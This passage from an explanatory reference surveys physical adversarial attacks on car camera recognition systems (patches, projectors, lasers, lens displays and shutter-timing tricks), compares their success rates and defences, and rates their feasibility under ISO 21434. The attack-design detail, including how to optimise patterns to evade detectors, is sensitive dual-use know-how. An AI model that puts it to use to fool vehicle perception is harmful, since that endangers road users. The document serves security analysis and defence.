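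That test was itself light-based. A photograph from the project shows two researchers holding a large white board, which would be easy to project onto, against the back of a car. The university's account gives no success rate, speed or light level, and the team will present the full study in November. If the pattern works equally well in print, a printed version would avoid the projector's problem with daylight.

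### Attacks that touch the camera

Some attacks fit neither category because the attacker alters the camera itself. The oldest example is a translucent sticker on the lens, which adds the same pattern to every picture. He and colleagues point out that anyone who inspects the camera will find the sticker, whereas the scratch used in their own attack looks like ordinary wear.

*Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes EvilEye, a see-through display fixed in front of the lens. A second sensor, such as another camera or a GPS receiver with a map of signs, detects which sign is coming, and the display shows a pattern prepared for it. The display sits so close to the lens that the camera records the pattern out of focus and in altered colours. The researchers therefore train a small neural network to predict how the pattern will look in the camera's image, much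 as Lovisotto and colleagues did for their projector.

These attacks stay with one vehicle, need no aiming and can affect how it reads every sign it passes. EvilEye can also change its pattern along the way, which a sticker cannot. But all three require time alone with the camera, and a mechanic or an owner cleaning the windscreen may find a display. An attacker with that access could cover the lens instead, but Han and colleagues say that many vehicles detect a blocked camera and switch off automatic steering, so an attacker who wants a specific wrong reading has a reason to use one of these attacks.

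### Patches and light side by side

| | Printed patch | Light on an object | Light into the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the object | Must attach it or place it in view | A clear line to the object | A clear line to the lens |
| Daylight | Keeps its contrast; tests at up to 30,000 lux | Visible projectors suit dusk or night; infrared driving tests at about 1,000 lux | Laser driving tests at about 500 lux |
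| Range | Fine patterns often fail beyond 10 to 20 m; generated signs worked at 30 m | Source usually within 3 m of the sign in driving tests | Laser up to 50 m from the car |
| Duration | Until somebody removes it | While the power lasts | While the beam stays on the lens |
| Choice of victim | Every vulnerable car that passes | Chosen moment, but other cars in view are exposed too | One camera |
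| Traces left | The patch itself | None on the object; equipment must be removed | None on the object; possible sensor damage from a strong laser |
| Equipment | A printer, or tape | From a lamp under $50 to a costly projector | Laser or lamp, often with an aiming device |
| Knowledge of the target | Usually a model to design on; none for tape | The same, plus light level, infrared filter or frame timing; none for phantoms | Often the camera model and its timing; little for blinding |
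| Evidence on commercial systems | False signs on two cars; one of four cars missed stickered stop signs; older Teslas misread a limit and a lane | A Tesla slowed for a projected person; a Mobileye device showed false limits | Spoiled pictures, but no chosen error in a commercial car |

The entry on access has one exception. The version of Guo and colleagues' flickering lamp that lets the attacker choose which wrong label the system gives also needs a sensor inside the target vehicle.

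### When is control over timing worth the loss of reliability?

The main advantage of light over a printed patch is that the sign looks normal before and after the attack. The attacker can wait for one vehicle, switch the light on for a few seconds and leave. An investigator who arrives later will find nothing on the sign, although the car may have stored pictures of the attack. The attacker can also adjust the light on the spot if the weather or the target changes.

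That advantage lasts only if the attacker also removes the equipment. A reader commenting on Schneier's *New Attack Against Self-Driving Car AI* (2024), a blog post about Guo and colleagues' lamp, pointed out that flashing diodes beside the road are evidence too.

A printed patch needs no operator, power supply or aiming, so the attacker can be far away when a car passes. The patch is also in place from the camera's first frame of the sign, which matters greatly for hiding the sign from a car that remembers signs it has already detected. However, everyone who passes can see the patch, and if it works, a series of cars making the same mistake at the same spot will attract attention.

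Printed attacks can also be more selective than the table suggests. Ma and colleagues propose putting their images on the back of a vehicle driving ahead of the victim or on a pedestrian's clothes, and both can leave when the attack is over. A laser-activated patch like that of Liu and colleagues is meant to combine print and light, but the attacker still has to aim the laser.

A simple model shows where the balance lies for an attacker who wants to affect one particular car. Suppose a patch works on that car with probability p, N other cars pass first, and each of them leads to the patch's removal with probability q. Light that works with probability r is the better choice if

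r > p · (1 − q)ᴺ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the patch succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the light succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and a patch is removed on average once per 1,000 passing cars. Light is then the better choice if more than about 590 cars pass between the patch going up and the target arriving. A busy road may carry that many in less than an hour, while a quiet lane could take days. If the attacker can put up the patch a minute before the target arrives, almost no cars pass first and the patch is better. Being able to time the attack is therefore most valuable where the attacker cannot approach the sign shortly beforehand or does not want to affect anyone else.

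The type of error matters even more. A hiding attack has to work almost continuously, so it gains little from good timing. An appearing attack may need to work for only half a second, and the attacker can choose the moment that does the most harm, such as when a lorry is close behind the target. A permanent false stop sign would affect more cars, but drivers would soon report it.

### Why the headline rates cannot be ranked

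| Headline rate | Attack | What counted as one result | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | Zimmer and colleagues' infrared lamp | A frame cropped to the sign | About 1,000 lux |
| 97% | Ma and colleagues' posters, on commercial cars | A whole pass | Sunny afternoon |
| 91.9% | Liu and colleagues' laser and patch | A frame, from the best 50 in a row | About 511 lux |
| 83.3% | Ma and colleagues' posters, on a research detector | Any frame from 0 to 30 m | 80 to 18,000 lux |
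| 81.8% | Burbano and colleagues' text signs | A photograph with the sign added digitally | As photographed |

The infrared lamp has the highest rate in this table, but its test did not require the classifier to find the sign. The laser's figure excludes about five sixths of each approach. The same kind of poster has two rates because one is measured per frame and the other per whole pass, where a single detection may be enough to decide the result. Ma and colleagues expect the stop-sign poster's rate to rise from 47.8 per cent of frames at night to 100 per cent at system level, because cars keep detected signs in memory. They did not test the commercial cars at night.

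The attacker's knowledge of the detector can matter more than all of these factors. Zhao and colleagues' pattern would rank near the top on the detector it was designed for but near the bottom on the others.

Errors that a model makes without any attack can also inflate the attack's success rate. When Burbano and colleagues tested their signs on photographs they had not used to design them, InternVL gave the attacker's intended answer in 51.3 per cent of cases. It gave the same answer in 33.1 per cent of cases without a sign. If those errors would have occurred anyway, the sign changed only (51.3 − 33.1) ÷ (100 − 33.1), or about 27 per cent, of the other answers. For GPT-4o, the same correction lowers the rate only from 81.9 to 81.5 per cent, because the model seldom made the error without a sign.

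Small numbers of runs also make the results less certain. An attack that fails in three runs out of three could still have a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After ten failures out of ten the limit is 26 per cent, and after 30 out of 30 it is just under 10 per cent. Counting frames instead of runs does not solve the problem, because 300 frames from a single drive all share the same lighting and the same placement of the patch or lamp.

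### What a fair comparison has to report

These requirements follow from the differences above. A study that claims one method is better than another should give at least the following.

1. The illuminance on the object, and how much the attacker's light adds to it. For infrared, lux is not enough, and the study should give the power per unit area in the band that the camera records.

2. The speed, the camera's sideways position and the success rate in each band of distance, including the point at which the car could first read the unaltered object and the last point at which it could brake.

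3. The share of all frames and the share of whole approaches in which the attack worked. Frames should not be left out because the beam missed the lens, and the study should say whether the model had to find the object itself.

4. The same drives with the object unaltered, and with a control such as a random pattern or plain light of the same strength. Without the control, a reader cannot tell whether the design matters or whether any sticker or lamp would do.

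5. What the attacker knew about the camera and the model, how many trial outputs the design used, and separate results for models that played no part in it.

6. The number of independent runs and the spread between them, with the patch or lamp set up afresh several times.

7. What the complete system did, such as showing a sign or braking, and how long the attacker spent at the scene.

The most useful test would compare a patch and a light source on the same sign, with the same car, at noon and again after dark.

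## Which defences work, and against which attacks?

The most dependable defences remove a physical condition that the attack needs. An infrared-blocking filter stops low-power infrared attacks on signs, and a global shutter prevents stripes, but neither helps against a projected image of a person or a stop sign shown on a television. Software defences could in principle cover more attacks, and several have done well in tests, but most of those tests used attacks that took no account of the defence. A harder test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get round it.

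### Filters, films and shutters

An infrared filter completely defeated the pattern Kühr and colleagues tested it against, and an attacker who knows about the filter can do little except use more power. Khan and colleagues note that some infrared light still gets through, but that the laser would have to be far stronger. If a filter let through 1 per cent, for example, an attacker would have to replace the 226-milliwatt laser that Sato and colleagues used by day with one of about 23 watts, which would endanger anyone near it.

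Blocking infrared with a filter worsens a camera's vision at night, and Zimmer and colleagues say infrared also helps cameras detect lane markings. A filter that moves aside after dark, as on many security cameras, would keep the benefits of infrared but leave the car exposed to attack at night, when infrared patterns stand out best.

It is unclear how many cars already have this protection. Khan and colleagues write that automotive cameras have filters blocking light above about 700 nanometres, but Zimmer and colleagues and Sato and colleagues both describe vehicles without them. Both accounts could be partly right, because a car may carry several types of camera.

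Zimmer and colleagues also tried protecting the sign with films that absorb infrared, but the films made it considerably harder to recognise in natural light. A camera without an infrared filter normally records some of the sun's infrared reflected from a sign, so a film that absorbs it probably changes how the sign looks to the cameras that need protecting.

Software can look for the infrared light instead. Sato and colleagues propose a detector based on the physical properties of reflected laser light, and report that it can detect 96 per cent of their attacks. Zimmer and colleagues' design uses a lamp, which does not produce the grainy speckle of a laser, so the detector would need a separate test against it.

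A global shutter instead removes the delay between rows, so a flickering lamp can still change the brightness of the whole sign from frame to frame but cannot produce stripes on it.

Köhler and colleagues point out that even with a global shutter, light aimed into the lens still reaches the sensor, so an attacker can still blind the camera. A global shutter also costs more, because it needs either a different type of sensor or memory to hold the whole frame, and replacing cameras already in use would cost more still. Sayles and colleagues explain that rolling shutters also appeal to manufacturers because they allow a higher frame rate.

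Guo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, keeping the rolling shutter and exposing the rows in a shuffled order. A stripe 50 rows high would then become 50 thin lines scattered over the picture. This should make it much harder to produce a chosen wrong label, but the attacker's light would still be in the picture. Köhler and colleagues found that many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones, so shuffling might help an attacker who only wants to hide objects. Moving objects would also have ragged edges, because neighbouring rows would show different moments.

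Domeke and colleagues also propose shifting the start of each frame or exposure by a small random amount, so that the regular pulses of their FLASH attack cannot keep hitting the same exposures. The shifts would also move the stripes made by Guo and colleagues' flickering lamp. On the camera they attacked, a shift of one millisecond would move the stripes by about 33 rows, more than a fifth of the height of a sign that covers 150 rows. Random shifts might not stop the version of the lamp attack that uses a sensor on the camera's power wire to detect the start of each frame. They also need changes to the camera's software and could upset systems that expect frames at regular intervals. Domeke and colleagues have not tested this defence either.

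### Rejecting a corrupted exposure

FLASH makes the exposures of one HDR picture inconsistent, so Domeke and colleagues built a filter that checks them before the camera merges them. It compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference. If an exposure differs too much from the reference, the filter leaves it out of the merge or gives it almost no weight.

In the earlier example, where pulses on the longest exposure tripled a surface's apparent brightness, leaving out that exposure restores the true value.

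In tests on 756 artificial night-time cases, the filter found the corrupted exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. It reduced the median brightness deviation from 60.46 to 12.60 per cent. Some error is expected because the long exposure normally supplies much of the detail in dark areas.

The test favoured the filter because each case had three exposures and the researchers corrupted only the longest. Real pulses can fall on several exposures. Sudden but harmless changes, such as passing headlights, might make the filter discard a good exposure.

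The filter has not run inside a commercial camera, because manufacturers do not give outsiders access to the separate exposures. The prototype took about 109 milliseconds to process each picture, while a camera running at 30 frames per second allows only about 33. Domeke and colleagues describe the code as unoptimised, so speed may be the easiest of these problems to solve.

They did not test an adaptive attacker, who might try to corrupt two exposures at once or increase the pulses gradually so that a reference taken from recent frames shifts with them.

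A camera that doesn't take its exposures in sequence doesn't need the filter. Switching HDR off would also stop FLASH, but many products don't have that setting, and the camera would lose detail in backlit scenes and at night.

### Detecting the pattern or retraining the model

SentiNet, a patch detector that Chou, Tramèr and colleagues published in 2018, looks for a small area with too much influence on the classifier's answer. It finds the part of a picture that contributed most to that answer and pastes it onto other, harmless pictures. If the classifier mislabels many of them as well, the pasted area is probably a patch, because an ordinary piece of a picture seldom has that effect.

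Lovisotto and colleagues ran SentiNet on frames from their SLAP projector attack, and it missed 93 to 100 per cent of them. The projection spreads over the whole sign, so there is no small, suspicious area for SentiNet to detect. The figures at 120 lux are the most useful, because the projections reliably fooled the classifiers at that light level, and SentiNet missed 93 to 95 per cent of them. At 600 lux many projections had no effect on the classifier, so SentiNet had less to find. The researchers had not designed the patterns to evade SentiNet, so an adaptive attacker might evade it more often.

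Resizing and padding each picture at random before classifying it didn't help, because the attacker's search for a pattern already averages over many sizes and positions. At 600 lux, the defence even made Gtsrb-CNN miss the sign more often, in 51 per cent of frames instead of 13.

Adversarial training did much better. The defender trains the model on altered pictures as well as normal ones, always with the correct label. In a common version, which Lovisotto and colleagues used, the training minimises

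J(x, y) + 0.2 · J(x + ε · sign(∇J), y)

where J is the model's error on picture x with correct label y. The gradient ∇J shows how a change to each pixel would affect the error, and ε is the size of the change. The second term therefore measures the error on a copy of the picture in which every pixel has moved one small step in the harmful direction. The researchers did not need to include any projections in the training.

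The table shows the share of frames in which each classifier missed the sign.

| Ambient light (lux) | Gtsrb-CNN, normal training | Gtsrb-CNN, adversarial training | Lisa-CNN, normal training | Lisa-CNN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 99.96% | 20.23% | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| 180 | 90.53% | 23.57% | 99.95% | 0.88% |
| 300 | 56.51% | 48.18% | 99.81% | 0.00% |
| 440 | 56.34% | 40.24% | 98.44% | 0.59% |
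| 600 | 12.79% | 10.91% | 69.05% | 0.04% |

Lovisotto and colleagues summarise this as stopping up to 80 per cent of attacks, which matches the result for Gtsrb-CNN at 120 lux. Lisa-CNN did better. Gtsrb-CNN improved much less at 300 and 440 lux, perhaps because many of its misses at those levels had little to do with the pattern's design.

Accuracy on normal signs fell slightly, from 98.47 to 98.08 per cent for Gtsrb-CNN and from 95.90 to 95.55 per cent for Lisa-CNN. For Gtsrb-CNN, the error rate still rose by about a quarter, from 1.53 to 1.92 per cent, which matters because a car encounters far more normal signs than attacked ones.

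These results probably overstate the protection. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they let the defender adapt but not the attacker, as they designed the patterns for the original classifiers and did not redesign them for the retrained ones. Changing the model alone can defeat a pattern. At 120 lux, a pattern designed for Lisa-CNN fooled the normal version of Gtsrb-CNN in only 6.8 per cent of frames. The researchers also tested these defences only on classifiers, so the results do not show whether a detector would find the sign.

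Köhler and colleagues built a detector for rolling-shutter stripes by adding a few layers to the recognition model's network. The network's first layer responds to edges and simple textures, so it is a good place to look for stripes. The detector classified 98.8 to 99.6 per cent of 3,560 test frames correctly and barely increased the running time. The researchers suggest that manufacturers could install it as a software update.

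The test stripes came from the same camera as the training stripes, and the researchers pasted them onto recorded video. Three of the four versions also raised about ten false alarms. At 30 frames per second, that rate would give a false alarm at least every 12 seconds on average, so a car would have to wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. An alarm also doesn't recover the hidden object. It can only warn the car not to rely on the camera, which may be enough for an attacker who wants the car to stop.

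Projected phantoms need a different check because they look like the objects they imitate. Nassi and colleagues, who demonstrated the attack, proposed software that examines an object's lighting, surface, depth and surroundings for signs that it is a flat picture.

### Maps, extra cameras, radar and lidar

Radar or lidar can detect a pedestrian whom a camera misses, because the pedestrian still reflects radio waves and laser pulses. A road sign, however, conveys its meaning through colours and lettering. Lidar may detect a panel on a pole, but Domeke and colleagues note that radar and lidar may not recover a sign's text or the colour of a traffic light. If light hides a stop sign from the camera, the other sensors may therefore not reveal the error.

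A false obstacle is easier to rule out with radar and lidar, because they detect nothing there. But the car still has to choose which sensor to rely on, and one Tesla slowed for a projected pedestrian despite having radar. Köhler and colleagues warn that it is hard to work out which sensor is wrong, and that a system becomes unsafe if it loses too much information. Domeke and colleagues add that a car may keep relying on a corrupted image if the camera reports no fault.

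A map is one of the few independent sources that can reveal a missing sign, but its value depends on what the car does when the map and camera differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack hides a sign from the camera in 90 per cent of approaches and that the map lacks 5 per cent of signs. If the car obeys any sign found by the camera or on the map, it misses the real sign in only 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 per cent of approaches, but it also obeys every false sign that the camera detects. If the car obeys only signs found in both sources, it ignores most false signs but misses the real one in 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 90.5 per cent of approaches. So a rule that protects against attacks that hide signs can leave the car vulnerable to attacks that create false ones, and vice versa.

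Guo and colleagues say that detailed maps are expensive to make and update, and may not cover rural roads or temporary signs at roadworks. An attacker could therefore choose a place where the map can't help.

A second camera helps most when the light enters only one lens. It helps less against a pattern projected onto a sign, because every camera facing the sign can see it, and SLAP's attack did not depend on knowing the exact camera. Guo and colleagues expect their stripes to fail on a second camera with a different exposure or focal length. But the defence works only if the car compares the two pictures. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, normally reads traffic lights with a telephoto camera and uses a wide-angle one only as a backup, so an attacker would need to fool only the telephoto camera.

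### Attacks on several sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors. In early fusion, the car combines the measurements before looking for objects, while in late fusion each sensor has its own detector and the car compares the results. Khan and colleagues found that only seven of the 48 studies in their review attack fusion. They also counted 16 papers that propose defences based on several sensors, often without evidence that fusion would stop the attack in question.

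Some of the seven show that sensor fusion does not guarantee safety. According to Khan and colleagues, *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes objects that disturb camera, lidar and radar at the same time. An attacker may not need to fool every sensor. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2024) presents an attack on only the camera in systems that combine it with lidar. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) presents an attack on only the lidar that keeps the false data consistent with what the camera records.

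Khan and colleagues propose attacking the camera and lidar together. An infrared laser would draw something like a pedestrian for the camera, while a second device would insert false lidar points at the same place. The attacker would need to align the two in space, and in time to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds.

They tested the idea by pasting pictures of pedestrians into recorded scenes and adding matching lidar points. In the example they show, the model detected a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74 and a real car with a confidence of 0.43.

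This test is weak evidence about light-based attacks on cameras, because a pasted photograph is far more convincing than anything an infrared laser has projected onto a sign so far. The model was PointPillars, which Khan and colleagues elsewhere list among the algorithms that process lidar data. If it ignored the camera, the test shows only that false lidar points can produce a false pedestrian. Khan and colleagues do not claim that the full attack would work on a real vehicle.

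Lidar can also fail without electronic interference. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which a roadside mirror costing tens of dollars made a real vehicle brake for an obstacle that wasn't there. The mirror reflects the lidar's pulses towards a real object. The lidar calculates positions as if the pulses had travelled in a straight line, so it places a copy of the object behind the mirror.

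The defence looks for large flat surfaces and applies three tests to suspicious points. The line from the sensor to each point must pass through the surface. The point must also appear to be behind the surface, where a direct pulse could not reach if the surface is opaque. The point should also look dim, because each pulse reflects off the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 80 per cent of the light makes the copy 0.8² = 64 per cent as bright as the object.

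On nine recordings of the real attack, the filter removed 96.31 per cent of the false points and kept 99.99 per cent of the genuine ones. In a simulator, it also prevented the unnecessary stops that the original attack caused. The filter does not address attacks that hide objects, and it cannot detect camera errors. It would help a car that uses lidar to check its camera, because that check depends on accurate lidar data.

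### Which defences have faced an attacker who knew about them?

An attacker with access to a software detector can include it in the search for a pattern. Instead of minimising only J, the score that the attack is meant to lower, the attacker minimises

J + μ · D

where D is the detector's alarm score and μ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding an alarm. A good result against old patterns says little about patterns made this way. But light gives the attacker fewer options than a digital image does. A flickering lamp can produce only horizontal stripes, for example, so it may be hard to find stripes that fool the model without setting off the alarm. Köhler and colleagues did not try.

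| Defence | Main target | Adaptive attacker | Known use in products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared filter | Infrared patterns | Would need much more power | Most ordinary cameras; disputed for cars |
| Global shutter | Stripes | Can still blind the camera | Some cameras |
| Shuffled rows or random timing | Stripes, FLASH | Not tested | Not known |
| Exposure rejection | FLASH | Not tested | Not known |
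| SentiNet | Patches | SLAP evaded it without adapting | Not known |
| Adversarial training | Projected patterns | Not tested by Lovisotto and colleagues | Not known |
| Köhler and colleagues' stripe detector | Stripes | Not tested | Not known |
| Combined sensors and maps | False or missing objects | A few attacks on fusion | Sensors in use; rules for conflicts mostly secret |
| MirrorGuard | False lidar objects | Considered, with full knowledge of the design | Not known |

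Manufacturers seldom publish their defences, so "not known" does not mean that no product has one. Some commercial cars also keep detected signs in memory, which is a partial defence, but only against attacks that hide signs.

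## Who could carry out such an attack, and has anyone done so?

A short search found no case of anyone maliciously using light or a patch to fool a recognition system in use. People do deliberately interfere with vehicles, but they use laser pointers, traffic cones, eggs and knives. Of the attacks described so far, the easiest for an amateur would be projecting a picture at night or putting a sticker on a sign, while tracking a moving car with a laser would be far harder.

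### What the incident records contain

The search covered news reports and two public collections: the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm involving AI systems, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on such systems run by the American research organisation MITRE. It did not cover regulators' crash and defect records, police files or insurance claims. An attack could also go unrecognised, because a driver whose car brakes for no apparent reason has little reason to suspect a projector. The result suggests that any such attacks have attracted little public attention, but it does not rule them out.

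The records do include demonstrations by researchers. The AI Incident Database first listed Keen Security Lab's road stickers as an incident, then downgraded the entry to an "issue" because it did not meet the criteria (*Tesla Autopilot's Lane Recognition Allegedly Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*). The database also holds a press report on a projector study, Hackread's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021). The closest case in ATLAS is a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's own team fooled a commercial face identification service. The team combined physical measures with ordinary hacking techniques, such as finding valid accounts, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, a copy of the ATLAS entry.

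Other entries describe accidents. In 2018 a Chinese system for catching jaywalkers flagged a celebrity after detecting her face on the side of a bus (AI Incident Database's *Picture of Woman on Side of Bus Shamed for Jaywalking*). A Tesla Model 3 mistook flags with the word "COOP" in red letters for traffic lights (AI Incident Database's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights*). Both systems mistook a harmless picture or object for something else, and projected phantoms exploit the same weakness. The search found no accident that anyone had traced to glare or a reflection. The closest cases are Tesla collisions with emergency vehicles that had flashing lights, but nobody has shown that the lights caused them.

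Some attackers have targeted AI. *Position* (2024), a paper on reporting AI security incidents, cites malicious software packages and malware that got past AI-based detectors. An attacker can carry out either kind of attack remotely, without being at the roadside.

### What people already do to aircraft, signs and robotaxis

Pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes on aircraft in the United States in 2025, 14 per cent fewer than in 2024, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). A separate FAA table lists 10,121 for 2025, but both figures are well above the 7,398 strikes in 2016. The FAA has received 337 reports of injuries from laser strikes since 2010.

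People point lasers at occupied aircraft thousands of times a year, although they risk up to five years in prison and seldom have anything obvious to gain. This is good evidence that some people would be willing to attack a car's camera, but little evidence that they have the skill. A laser beam has spread out by the time it reaches an aircraft, and a brief flash is enough to dazzle a pilot, whereas an attack on a car's camera needs a steady aim. Pilots also notice and report the light, while a camera may only record a bad picture.

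No comparable count turned up for surveillance cameras, although news coverage of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong described people pointing lasers at them. No official figures turned up for vandalised road signs either, but an online textbook from eCampusOntario refers to a television report about graffiti on signs around Atlanta as a possible hazard for automated vehicles. Graffiti shows that people can reach a sign, mark it and leave, but ordinary graffiti is not designed to fool a model.

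People interfere with robotaxis, or driverless taxis, in much more direct ways. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* (2024) describes people stopping cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, by standing in front of them or putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. Waymo also sued a resident whom it accused of slashing tyres on 19 vehicles in three days, causing nearly $22,000 in damage. The company called attacks on cars with passengers "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips.

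In Denver, police linked one man to about 30 attacks on Waymos in the autumn of 2026. He blocked the robotaxis with his own car and traffic cones, then threw eggs at them, as Rob Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The police had pictures of him and his car. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times*, cleaning cost about $2,000, but prosecutors doubted that he had committed a crime because he had done no lasting damage. In Los Angeles, a man climbed onto a Waymo and pulled pieces off its lidar, and police arrested him the same day (Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo* (2026)).

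These cases show that some people will disable a driverless car for fun or out of anger, in full view of its cameras. None of them needed to know anything about its recognition model. The cone works because the car is designed to be cautious, not because the model misidentifies the cone.

### How carmakers rate the effort an attack takes

Carmakers commonly assess such risks with ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity. They rate the possible harm to safety, finances, operation and privacy from negligible to severe, and the feasibility of each attack route from very low to high. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that a high feasibility rating means the attack takes little effort. Carmakers then combine the two ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5.

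The standard does not prescribe how to rate feasibility, but an annex offers three example methods. The most detailed adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the example values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the weakness and to develop and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
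| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

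The other two methods are much cruder. One considers only the attacker's route and rates every attack that needs physical access as very low. The other multiplies four scores from a system for rating software flaws. It also rates every such attack as very low, because the product for physical access cannot exceed 0.91 and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. It is also unclear whether a light attack counts as physical access, since an attacker can shine a lamp at the camera from across the road without touching the car. If an assessor classes this as "adjacent" instead of "physical", the first method raises the rating from very low to medium.

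The points method has its own weakness. Breier and Hou show that it can give one way of disturbing a chip any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker is and whether anyone has published the technique. They studied attacks on electronics, but the same should hold for cameras. Once researchers publish a working attack, the next person needs much less time, and the score for elapsed time may fall from 17 to 4.

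*SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), an earlier attempt to apply the standard to cameras, shows how much depends on such choices. In it, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues rated more than 30 published attacks. Two projector attacks and a laser attack on traffic light recognition received the highest risk value, 5, while the sticker method of Zhao and colleagues received only 2. The sticker lost points because its designers knew the model's parameters. But the ratings ignored elapsed time and replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which researchers had tested the attack. An attack tested from tens of metres away therefore counted as easier than one tested at close range, even if it required a dark road or a beam that was hard to keep on target.

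### What UN Regulation 155 requires

In countries that apply UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system to get a new type of car approved. The certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks identified and test that protection. It must also be able to detect attacks and preserve data for investigating them, and it must report to the approval authority at least once a year. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* says these requirements closely match ISO 21434. The United States does not apply the regulation.

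An annex lists threats that every assessment must cover, but light and adversarial images are not among them. The closest threats are "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, for example with a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The measures listed for these two threats control remote and unauthorised access, so they would not protect against a pattern of light on a road sign. However, manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk and find another suitable measure where the listed one does not fit.

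So the regulation probably covers these attacks, but much depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment. Approval authorities test a sample of the protections and must focus on risks the manufacturer rated high. If the manufacturer uses a method that rates all physical attacks as very low risk, an authority has little reason to test them. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the annual reports that go to the authority, so a manufacturer could know of an attack that is not in any public database.

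### Three attacks rated

The ratings below are this reference's own illustration and do not come from a published assessment. They use the standard's example points and assume the attacker can build on published research.

| Factor | Sticker that hides a stop sign | Projected pedestrian at night | Laser that tracks a moving car's camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month (4) | Up to a week (1) | Up to a month (4) |
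| Expertise | Proficient (3) | Proficient (3) | Expert (6) |
| Knowledge | Confidential (7) | Public (0) | Confidential (7) |
| Window of opportunity | Easy (1) | Moderate (4) | Difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Standard (0) | Specialised (4) |
| Total and rating | 15, medium | 8, high | 31, very low |
| Dominant factor | Knowledge | Window of opportunity | Window of opportunity |

Nearly half of the sticker's points come from knowledge of the car's recognition model. Anyone can put a printed sheet on a sign at night, but stickers designed on public models failed against three of the four commercial cars in the UC Irvine tests. The attack on the fourth car needed no secret knowledge, so its total would drop to 8 and its rating would rise to high.

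Half of the projected pedestrian's points come from the window of opportunity, because the attacker needs darkness, a suitable surface, a power supply and a place to stand without arousing suspicion. Many roads offer all of these on some nights, so the window is rated moderate rather than difficult. An attacker who wanted to hide a real stop sign from a particular model of car would instead need confidential knowledge (7), an expert (6), up to a month (4) and a stronger projector (4). With the same window, the total is 25 and the rating falls to very low.

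The operator has only a few seconds to use the laser and must keep the beam on the lens throughout. Even an attacker who obtained all the confidential information would score 24 points, a low rating. One who had to develop the method from scratch over six months would score 44.

The points measure effort, not the chance of success or the harm. A projected pedestrian scores as highly feasible, but the Tesla in the experiment slowed only slightly. A slight change in one judgement can also change an attack's rating. If an assessor considered the car's model strictly confidential, the sticker would score 19 points, one short of a low rating.

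### Would an attacker choose something simpler?

Gilmer and colleagues objected that anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it. This fits the record well, since people who wanted to stop a robotaxi used a cone or stood in front of it. A cone would score at most 1 point on the standard's scale, so a projector has no advantage for stopping a robotaxi. One of the standard's examples similarly bases the feasibility of the whole threat on the easiest route to a given outcome.

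Covering a sign is comparable to projecting light only when both produce the same outcome, and unlike covering a sign, a projector can single out one car. That might attract someone who wants to cause a crash and have the car blamed, such as a person staging an accident for insurance money or trying to discredit a manufacturer. These motives are plausible, but the records contain no evidence that anyone has acted on them.

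However, the laser, the most selective of the three attacks, is also the hardest to carry out. Most of the cruder ways to injure a particular person are more reliable.

A light-based attack may leave evidence, because the data that manufacturers must preserve under Regulation 155 may include pictures of it. An attacker some distance away is still more likely to remain unidentified than the man in Denver, who stood in front of the cameras while throwing eggs at them.

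An attack that works on one car may also work on every other car with the same software, so an attacker could reuse a single design many times or threaten a whole fleet with it. But each use makes discovery more likely, and once the attack is discovered, the manufacturer can change the software.

The argument that simpler sabotage would do the job therefore holds for most people who want to annoy, delay or damage, but it is weaker for a patient attacker with money and a reason to hide, such as a state. Even for that attacker, a method that works in the laboratory may fail outside it. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that the military should judge such attacks by whether they are feasible in operations and what effect they could have. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* tested patches in a desert against models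 that analyse aerial and satellite pictures. The patches were far harder to use successfully than in earlier tests, and the study concludes that the real-world threat may be overstated.

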